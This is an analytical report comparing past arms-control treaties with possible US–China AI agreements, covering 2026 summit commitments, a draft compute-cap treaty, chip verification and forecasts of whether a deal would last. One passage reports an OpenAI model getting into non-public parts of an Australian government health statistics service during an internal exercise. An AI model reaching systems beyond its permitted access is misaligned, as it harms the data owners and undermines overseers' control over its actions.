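| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Low, later high | Yes | Keep more warheads | US left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No | High | No | Very little | Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes, until 2001 | Medium, later high | Yes | Build the same missile | Russia broke it |
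| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | No | Yes | Low, later high | Yes | Sanctions, aid to Ukraine | Russia broke it in 2014 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No | Yes | Medium | Yes | Resume enrichment | US left in 2018 |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | No | Yes | High | No | Tariffs | China missed the targets |

The agreements that held differed most from those that failed in how much the parties gave up by complying. That sacrifice stayed small in five of the six agreements that held and in none of those that failed. In three of the failures it grew over time, as the United States became more interested in missile defence or as Russia came to want missiles and territory it had promised to do without.

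In all six agreements that held, each side could take back what it had conceded if the other cheated. That was true of only three of the agreements that failed. Among the other failures, Ukraine could not recover its warheads, the United States had given up germ weapons for good, and new tariffs on China would have hurt American importers.

Easy verification seems to help but is far from sufficient, since all six successes had it, at least for most of their terms, and so did five of the six failures. Senate approval was only slightly more common among the successes (four of six) than among the failures (three of six). Every success went through a change of government or power, compared with four of the failures. Agreements that last for decades have more time to go through such a change, so this difference is not evidence that upheaval protects them.

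Twelve cases cannot prove much. These are well-known agreements picked partly because of how they ended, so the even split between success and failure does not show how often great-power agreements fail in general. The scores also depend on hindsight. It is easy to call a limit burdensome after a government has broken it, and Gorbachev might have called the INF Treaty's limits easy to accept.

The table's strongest result is fragile. If the burden of compliance had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance that all five low-burden agreements would be among the six that held is 6 in 792, or 0.8 percent. But Dodge argues that New START required most of its cuts from the United States, which would make its burden medium. The ABM Treaty's burden could also be rated low to the end, because the missile threat that Washington cited had not yet materialised. With those two changes, the chance of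 a split at least as uneven rises to 12 percent. The table also compares five features, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a pattern by chance.

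## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and which precedents apply

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have signed no agreement that limits AI. Their leaders have made several political commitments, most of which are promises to talk. The only written commitment that restricts a specific act dates from 2024 and concerns nuclear weapons.

### What the leaders have agreed

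Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Officials had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, but they did not hold a second before Biden left office.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI safety. The US trade representative said chip export controls never came up, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

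The dialogue developed around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams first discussed AI during trade consultations. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of what the leaders then agreed. The text establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November, and provides for a communication channel for AI incidents.

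The American account matches this on substance but uses a different name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference is harmless, but it shows that two governments can leave a meeting with different versions of a point that one of them says is settled.

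The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but that "we didn't get into the definition". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", again without details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

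The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement on military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

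### What would count as breaking them

These are political commitments, though some barely qualify as such. None is a treaty, and nothing published suggests that either government meant to be legally bound.

| Understanding | Form | What could count as breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Political commitment, in each side's written account | Letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon |
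| Government dialogue on AI, May 2026 | Political commitment, announced by China's Foreign Ministry | Refusing to hold talks |
| Regular dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment, in each side's written account | Cancelling the talks, or never opening the channel |
| "Guardrails", November 2026 | Spoken remark by Trump | Nothing identifiable |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken account by Bessent | Depends on which version applies |

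The nuclear promise is clear but almost impossible to verify, because whether a launch system waits for a person depends on procedures and code that neither country will show the other. Both countries will probably keep it anyway. Neither government has shown any wish to hand its nuclear decisions to a machine, so keeping the promise requires them to give up little.

The two versions of the military accord would have very different effects. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an operator. If the accord covers "any military decisions", using that mode would break it, and the United States has no plans to give the mode up. If it covers only major operations, it permits the gun, as well as a drone that picks its own targets in a battle that a general has ordered. Any future accusation of a breach would therefore depend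 on the accord's exact wording, but no text seems to exist.

The incident channel has a similar gap. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not define an incident, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's worry, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

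During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, the September understandings would not have settled whether Washington had to report the incident, or how soon, so a government that stayed silent could deny breaking any promise.

The easiest promise to check is the November exchange. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for it. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, and either side could call that discussion the exchange.

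### Precedents for talking

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which outlasted the Cold War, is the most encouraging precedent for the new AI channel. But it included rules of conduct, shared signals and a yearly meeting of naval officers, none of which the AI channel has yet. A planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication may be closer to that model, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found that the Chinese statement announcing it gave few details.

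The United States' experience with China is less encouraging. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, which shows that a channel built for crises can go unanswered during one. China has also stopped a dialogue over an unrelated dispute, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan.

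Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, which is one small sign of resilience. But the 2015 promise on commercial hacking also held for a while because relations were good, then failed as they soured. Another Trump–Xi meeting is due in Miami in mid-December, so the dialogue currently has both leaders' attention, though it will face a harder test when one of them is angry.

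Some American officials want to keep the talks modest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a statement that Stan quotes. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes a September summit that ended without a formal AI agreement. That result was probably intended.

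### A binding alternative

The most detailed proposal for a binding agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., November 2025) sets out a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

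The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is 20 times the 10²⁴ cap.

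To verify this, the parties would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading model from 2022, would have to keep them at a declared site where inspectors could check their use. Smaller clusters would be exempt because they would take so long to reach the cap. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years.

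The draft also bans some research, including work on making training more efficient, because a limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, in about four and a half years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today. Verifying a research ban is much harder than counting chips, and the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

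Enforcement starts with measures such as sanctions and could extend to sabotaging or destroying data centres. The threat of force might be credible against a small country outside the agreement, but it is much less credible between the United States and China, the coalition's two leaders, because both have nuclear weapons and an attack on Chinese data centres could start a war. If either cheated, the other's most likely response would be to resume its own training. Fred Iklé would have called that response restorative, and he doubted that such responses deter cheating.

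Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and the events of 2026 support this. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed strong regulation meant to "control and suppress" AI and would not allow it. Stan notes that Beijing had dismissed the AI industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering.

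### The naval treaty and the germ-weapons ban

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued in May 2026 for talks with China but against signed limits on AI. It cited the interwar naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Each case is a valid warning, but of a different problem, and neither fully supports the institute's conclusion.

The Washington Naval Treaty's main limits held for about fourteen years, which would be a very long pause in AI, so the treaty is a poor example of a limit that governments ignored. It is better evidence that limits move competition elsewhere, as they did from battleships to cruisers. AI developers who could not train larger models would work on better data and algorithms, or use more computation to run the models they had. The treaty also shows that a limit can lapse just when a government most wants to be free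 of it.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention as badly as critics of treaties say, but the convention had no inspections, so its failure is evidence against limits that nobody can check. The INF Treaty is the fairer test of what verification adds, because it had intrusive inspections until 2001 and Russia broke it only after they ended. Talks alone may not have done better, since Moscow built its germ weapons programme even though Washington had already given up such weapons.

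R Street's recommendation is achievable and close to what the two governments are doing now. Its weakness is that talks do not stop either side from building anything. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous the next few generations of AI are, which cannot be determined from the history of arms control.

### Yudkowsky and a critic

That disagreement is clearer in a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for a treaty, and a critic cited the Budapest Memorandum and Biopreparat as reasons to distrust one.

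The Budapest Memorandum is the weaker of the two examples. Russia broke it after Ukraine had given up warheads it could not take back, whereas a country that pauses its training runs keeps its chips and engineers. The comparison is closer if a country loses something it can't recover by pausing. The United States might never regain a lead of several months if it gave one up, and a country that let inspectors disable its chips would be nearer to Ukraine's position.

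Biopreparat is a much better example, because a forbidden training run could pass as ordinary commercial computing, much as germ-weapons work passed as vaccine production. The MIRI draft's limits on chips should be easier to enforce than the germ-weapons ban was, because the Soviet Union never had to admit inspectors, and because germs grow in any fermenter while large training runs need specialised chips that very few companies can make. Research would still be about as hard to police as a vaccine laboratory.

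Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone, including its builders. If he is right, a cheater would gain nothing by winning. Neither historical case shares this premise. Biopreparat's managers, for example, expected their weapons to kill other people.

The premise matters because it changes the value of cheating. Suppose a government values a decisive lead at 100 and its own destruction at −1,000, and the chance that superintelligence destroys everyone is *r*. Building it is then worth

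100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r* = 100 − 1,100*r*

This is positive when *r* is below about 9 percent. A leader who puts the risk at 50 percent would not build it even in secret. One who puts it at 1 percent would be strongly tempted to cheat, and would need the threat of detection and a serious penalty to comply. The numbers are invented to show how the incentive to cheat falls as *r* rises. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), an AI safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Other experts' estimates vary widely above and below that.

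Even if both leaders were convinced of the danger, each would still have to worry that the other was not. Neither could escape the risk by holding back if the other went ahead. Both countries would still need inspections, although shared fear would make cheating less tempting.

Neither leader currently talks as if he accepts Yudkowsky's premise. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Xi said the same month that the two countries could keep AI under human control. If their estimates of the risk rose sharply, perhaps after a serious accident, the case for a treaty would become much stronger, and some of the more pessimistic precedents would matter less.

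### Private developers

Private companies build most advanced AI, largely for non-military customers, whereas governments built or ordered the battleships and missiles covered by earlier treaties. An American president who agreed to a cap on AI would therefore need legal power to impose it on companies, which would probably require a new law from Congress. The Phase One trade deal is a useful precedent because China did worst on the promises that depended on companies.

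Companies can also hold back without an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was easing off too. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, ABC News reports. A company can easily reverse a slowdown it announced on its own, and the slowdown doesn't bind rivals in China.

Private development makes secrets harder to keep, at least in the United States. Staff move between companies, talk to journalists and sometimes resign publicly, as an Anthropic researcher did that month. A secret American training run would probably leak faster than Biopreparat did. China's government has more control over what its engineers say, so an agreement that relied on leaks would reveal more about the United States than about China. American senators would not welcome that imbalance, though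 Chinese negotiators might.

### Counting chips

Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of military AI with pathogens seems right for software. A model is a file that anyone can copy onto a few drives, and an inspector who sees a weapon wait for a human operator learns little about what it will do after a software update. Chips are closer to the equipment that makes nuclear fuel. They have both civilian and military uses, but only a few factories can make the best ones, and running large numbers of them takes a lot of electricity and cooling.

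The difficulty depends on how large a violation inspectors have to catch. The table assumes a cheater wants to finish a secret run in 90 days using H100 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of the secret run | Chips needed | Electrical power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI cap | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
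| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

A site with 320 chips could be hidden in an ordinary office building. One with 32,000 would need as much power as a small town, so satellites or electricity records would have a fair chance of revealing it. The MIRI cap would therefore be easy to break on a small scale but hard to break on a large one. Small violations would matter little at first, because the resulting models would be weaker than many that already exist. They would matter more each year if methods kept improving despite the research ban. Newer chips also do more work per kilowatt, so a hidden site could be smaller.

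Governments can already control much of the legal trade in chips. According to Stan, Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, and Chinese customs then blocked most of the deliveries. Smuggling is harder to control. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for four secret training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

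The uncertainty in that range is as troubling as its size. To verify a limit, each country would first have to declare the chips it already had, and the other would have no good way to tell whether the list was complete. China also makes its own chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that these are probably many years behind, but a cheater could make up the difference by using more of them. Outsiders can count them only with access to Chinese factories.

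Inspections can also miss work done abroad. Germany escaped inspectors by working in Soviet Russia, and an AI developer can do so without leaving home by renting computing power in a third country. The American restrictions of November 2026 covered overseas data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers, which suggests that Washington takes this risk seriously. A two-country agreement would also need to cover overseas data centres, or have the cooperation of every country with large ones.

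### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. The same cluster can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Letting foreign inspectors read the code would show them what the chips are computing, but it would also expose trade secrets and perhaps military secrets, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

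*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, meant to confirm that a facility is following the rules while revealing as little as possible about its work. The layers are largely independent, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, through methods such as whistleblower programmes.

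They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Their study covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so a rule as strict as MIRI's cap, which a few hundred chips could break, would need more sensitive verification. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly find approaches that look robust even against a determined state, though most would first need serious investment in research and equipment.

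Getting both governments to trust the monitoring equipment may be as hard as obtaining it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A Chinese official who suspects that an American chip is being used for spying will not accept it for impartial monitoring, and the United States would react the same way to a Chinese device in its data centres. The two governments would probably have to design the monitors jointly, or let each side take samples apart. American and Soviet experts spent years on comparable problems with missiles, which were much simpler than AI chips.

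Some preparation could start without a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The joint measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 were roughly this kind of exchange, and the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty two years later. But the measurements came fourteen years after the treaty was signed. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, fourteen years of better methods would reduce the computation needed for a given AI result by a factor of about two million.

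### A decisive lead

Timing also makes a possible decisive lead very dangerous to an agreement. Many AI researchers think a sufficiently capable system could speed up its own improvement, and the first developer to build one might then stay ahead for good. Others expect rivals to catch up within months, as they usually have so far. If the first group is right, a government that thought it would probably win might cheat even if it was certain to be caught afterwards.

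Inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run before it ended. If the run took 90 days and inspectors needed 120 to find it and persuade their governments, the cheater would already have the model. It also couldn't convincingly give the model up. Workers dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar over several years in plain view, but a government that deleted a model could keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. Correcting a violation afterward worked for the radar and for Iran's excess heavy water, but it is barely possible here.

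An agreement could reduce the danger by setting its limits well below the level at which a decisive lead seems possible. A cheater would then have to go far past the cap, using many more chips for longer, before it gained much. This is the best argument for a cap as low as MIRI's. But a cap that low would be very hard to negotiate, because both countries would have to give up AI systems they are already selling.

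## How to forecast whether a particular deal will hold

Forecasting whether a deal will hold takes five steps:

1. Write a question with a date and a test that an outsider could apply.
2. Split it into stages, each of which assumes that the earlier ones succeeded.
3. Find a base rate for each stage, from more than one reference class.
4. Adjust each rate for what is unusual about this deal.
5. List the events that would change the estimate, before any of them happens.

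### The question and its date

Forecasters should usually estimate whether the parties will still be observing the deal's main limits on a given date, and they must also settle what counts as evidence. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters whether the United States and China would build neural networks into their nuclear command systems by 2028, with public reports confirming it by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 percent chance of doing so and a 35 percent chance that the public would find out, or 21 percent for both. For China the figures were 70 and 15 percent, or about 11 percent. Because the question required public confirmation, a "yes" was about half as likely for China as for the United States, even though the forecaster thought China more likely to build the networks in.

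Forecasts about arms limits have the same problem, because cheating can stay hidden for years. It is therefore worth giving two probabilities, one that the parties will comply and one that someone will have publicly shown that they did not.

### The formula

For a deal that two governments have signed, the stages multiply:

P(holds to year *n*) = P(approved given signed) × P(enters into force and is implemented given approved) × (1 − *h*)ⁿ

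Here *n* is the number of years from the day the limits take effect, and *h* is the chance each year that a party breaks the main limits or leaves the deal. If *h* is 5 percent, the chance that the deal lasts ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That chance is 82 percent if *h* is 2 percent, and 35 percent if *h* is 10 percent.

Each probability should be conditional on success at the earlier stages. For example, a treaty that has won the votes of 67 senators has support in both parties, so its *h* should be lower than that of a typical signed treaty.

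The formula gives no credit to a treaty that never takes effect but that both countries observe anyway, as they did with SALT II. Something similar can happen after a deal expires. Global Zero's *From SALT to START* notes that Washington and Moscow said they would keep honouring the SALT I limits while they negotiated SALT II. These cases need a separate branch, which adds

P(not in force given signed) × P(observed anyway) × (1 − *k*)ⁿ

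where *k* is the yearly chance that the informal restraint ends. It is usually higher than *h*, because either side can stop without notice.

### Base rates for the yearly risk

Three reference classes give quite different values for *h*:

| Reference class | Endings or failures | Years observed | Yearly rate | Left after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US treaties and executive agreements, 1982–2012 | About 1,500 | About 129,500 | 1.2% | 89% |
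| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear limits | 3 | 106 | 2.8% | 75% |
| Four informal or executive agreements between rivals | 3 | 62 | 4.9% | 61% |

The top row comes from Nyarko's study of 7,966 agreements. Most were routine, and many ended on schedule, so the rate is weak evidence about arms limits.

The nuclear row covers SALT I, SALT II, the ABM and INF treaties, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START. The three failures are the American breach of SALT II in 1986, the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the Russian missile that breached the INF Treaty, which Washington made public in 2014. With so few failures, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8 percent.

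The bottom row combines the Iran nuclear deal, the promise on commercial hacking, the Phase One purchases and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Without Incidents at Sea, the rate would be about 40 percent a year instead of 5 percent, so the result depends more on the choice of cases than on the arithmetic.

A forecaster can combine the classes by weighting them. Weights of 20, 50 and 30 percent, in the order of the table, give 3.1 percent a year.

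### Why the yearly risk changes

A constant *h* simplifies the calculation, but the real risk varies from year to year. The Iran deal, for example, was in much more danger in the year after Trump took office than in the year before. If the risk to an executive agreement is 8 percent in an ordinary year and 35 percent in the year a new president takes office, its chance of surviving five years that include one new president is 0.92⁴ × 0.65, or 47 percent. A constant annual risk of 14 percent gives about the same result.

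It is harder to predict when power will shift. Japan accepted a lower naval ratio than Britain and the United States in 1922 and rejected it twelve years later. New technology can also make a limit more burdensome, as better missile defences did with the ABM Treaty, or easier to evade.

Survival models like Nyarko's can handle this. They multiply a baseline risk, which can change as an agreement ages, by a factor for each of its features:

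*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*xβ*)

Here *x* stands for the features, such as whether the agreement is a treaty, and *β* for how strongly each affects the risk. For a single deal, it is simpler to write down a separate *h* for each year and multiply the yearly chances of survival.

### A cap on large training runs

Suppose that in January 2027 Trump and Xi sign a deal capping AI training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP from 1 January 2028, with declared data centres and inspections. This cap is at the top of the range GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* calls workable, and is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. We want to forecast whether both countries will still be observing the cap on 1 January 2033.

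The leaders could make the deal as a Senate treaty or an executive agreement. In the table, the "Record" column comes from past cases, and the other two are based on judgement.

| Input | Record | Treaty | Executive agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved before the cap starts | 50% | 40% | 95% |
| In force and carried out, if approved | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| Yearly risk once in force (*h*) | 3.1% | 10% | 14% |
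| Observed anyway, if not in force | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Yearly risk to that informal restraint (*k*) | 3.1%, assumed equal to *h* | 20% | 20% |
| **Still observed after five years** | **73%** | **22%** | **28%** |

For the treaty, the calculation starts with 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90⁵, or 16.5 percent. The chance that both sides observe a cap that is not in force adds 0.72 × 0.25 × 0.80⁵, or 5.9 percent, for a total of 22.4 percent.

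Four of the eight major nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow won Senate approval within a year. The estimate here is lower than that 50 percent rate because Trump would need 23 Democratic votes. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0 in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association, but New START, the most recent of the eight, won only 13 votes from outside the president's party. An executive agreement doesn't need a Senate vote, so its estimate is 95 percent, short of 100 only because the deal could still collapse late.

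Six of the seven nuclear treaties that the Senate approved took effect. An AI cap would be harder to carry out because it needs untested monitoring equipment and probably a new law to bind American companies. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took eighteen months to pass the implementing law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. An executive agreement gets a lower figure here because Congress would not yet have shown any support for the cap.

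The yearly risks are well above the historical rate because AI companies can hide a small training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and because a lead in AI may be worth more. Better training methods would raise the risk over time.

The two totals are too close to show which form is better. If the yearly risk to the executive agreement were 18 percent instead of 14, the totals would be about equal.

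The gap between the treaty estimate and the record is much larger, and more than half of it comes from the branch where the treaty is not in force. Both countries mostly observed three of the four arms treaties that took effect years after signature or never. They gave up little under those limits, whereas this cap would stop companies from building products they want to sell. That difference justifies a large adjustment, but perhaps not one this large.

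Small downward adjustments also compound. Five stages that each have a 90 percent chance of success give 59 percent overall, but a cautious forecaster who puts each at 80 percent gets 33 percent. Comparing the result with the unadjusted record guards against this. Someone who trusted the record more might reasonably put the treaty's chances at 35 percent.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help most. The ranges are judgement too.

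| Input | Treaty: range tried | Treaty: result | Executive agreement: range tried | Executive agreement: result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | 20–70% | 15–33% | 90–99% | 27–29% |
| In force and carried out | 50–90% | 18–27% | 30–85% | 16–39% |
| Yearly risk once in force | 3–25% | 30–13% | 5–30% | 46–11% |
| Observed anyway | 5–75% | 18–34% | 0–30% | 27–31% |

For the executive agreement, the yearly risk matters most by a wide margin. For the treaty, Senate approval matters slightly more than the yearly risk in a five-year forecast, but the yearly risk matters more in a ten-year one. A forecaster with limited time to study the treaty should probably count likely Senate votes first. For the executive agreement, it would be better to study who might win the 2028 election and what they have said about the deal.

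### Oliver Guest's forecast

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast how long the United States and China would take to agree on rules for dangerous AI training runs. The forecast period starts when officials and the public become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible.

If that happened in both countries, and advocates pushed hard for a deal, Guest saw about a 40 percent chance of serious negotiations. This is the product of a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted and a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would then begin. To estimate how long a deal would take, Guest averaged five reference classes:

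| Reference class | Weight | Average years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms agreements | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power since 1945 | 30% | 3.2 |

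The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered the estimate to four, with a 90 percent range of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry.

The inspection agreements raise the average considerably and are a poor match because Guest timed them from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement took effect, which includes ratification and periods when nobody was in a hurry. Without them, the average is 3.3 years. All five classes contain only agreements that governments reached. Guest looked for data on how often proposed agreements succeed and found none, so the 40 percent is based on judgement.

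Guest also gave a 70 percent chance that within six months of signature the deal would be either fully in force or "informally mostly followed". But the Arms Control Association lists dates for seven signed nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, and only two took effect within six months. SALT I took about four months, and the INF Treaty took a week less than six. Including the ABM Treaty, which took effect on the same day as SALT I, raises the count to three of eight, or 38 percent.

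Agreements with many parties have often taken longer to enter into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, took almost nineteen months. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but the Senate never voted on it, and in 2019 the government announced that it would not join.

More of the treaties meet Guest's looser test, "informally followed", but they required little of either side in the first six months. New START, for example, gave both sides until 2018 to reach its limits. An AI cap would restrict companies much sooner and would depend on inspections. Even under the INF Treaty, the fastest of the nuclear treaties with on-site inspections, inspectors didn't start work until almost seven months after signature.

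Two points favour Guest's estimate. Frightened governments can move quickly, since the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which followed the Cuban missile crisis, was in force two months after signature. Guest also thought there was at least a 40 percent chance that the deal would be less formal than a treaty, and such deals can take effect quickly, as the Phase One trade deal did in 30 days. If informal deals have an 85 percent chance of taking effect within six months and treaties have a 38 percent chance, then a 40 percent chance of an informal deal gives about 57 percent overall. That seems a better estimate than 70 percent, though it is within the 40 to 80 percent range that Guest thought further research might support. The chance that inspections would be working in time is much lower.

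### What forecasting platforms expect

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, has asked whether the United States and China will reach an agreement before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. In June 2026, the 144 forecasters who had answered put the chance at 9 percent.

Older questions show how much the wording matters. In autumn 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 26 percent chance that both countries would sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development before 2030, but only a 16 percent chance that both would be party to one by then. For 2035 the figures were 40 and 25 percent. The second figure is about 62 percent of the first in both cases, which suggests that forecasters expected more than a third of signed treaties not to be binding by the deadline. This inference is rough, because only 26 people answered one question and 22 the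 other.

Small groups of forecasters can also change their minds a lot. In January 2025, the Metaculus question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* had 19 forecasters and stood at 35 percent for a signature before 2030 and 59 percent before 2035. The forecast for another Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, was steadier. In October 2024, it stood at 20 percent for 2030 and 30 percent for 2035.

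In March 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23 percent for the end of 2033, with very little trading. A moratorium counts only if it has serious enforcement, which makes the criteria stricter than those of the Metaculus questions.

The 9 percent is the most useful of these figures because it is recent and draws on the most forecasters. It predates the autumn summits, which produced a dialogue and an incident channel but no limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from July 2026, argues against treating the talks as a negotiation over limits. If the chance of a deal before 2029 is 9 percent, and such a deal has about a 25 percent chance of lasting five years, the chance of both is about 2 percent.

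### How good forecasters are at this

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that on average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Some amateurs did much better in later forecasting tournaments, but most of the questions in those tournaments closed within a year or so. There is little evidence that anyone can predict whether a treaty will still hold in five or ten years.

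Just before the September 2026 summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement on AI in *AI Safety*. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible. Both forecasts were correct, but summits seldom produce binding limits, so anyone who always predicted "no major deal" would also have a good record.

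The professionals in the 2022 study by Wehsener and colleagues used much the same method as the one described here. To estimate the chance that China would fight over disputed territory before 2028, they counted past clashes, adjusted for recent events, and arrived at 27 percent. They argued at length over whether to count a deadly clash with India in 2020, because nobody could establish exactly where it happened. Most of their forecasts run to 2028, so it is too early to score them fully.

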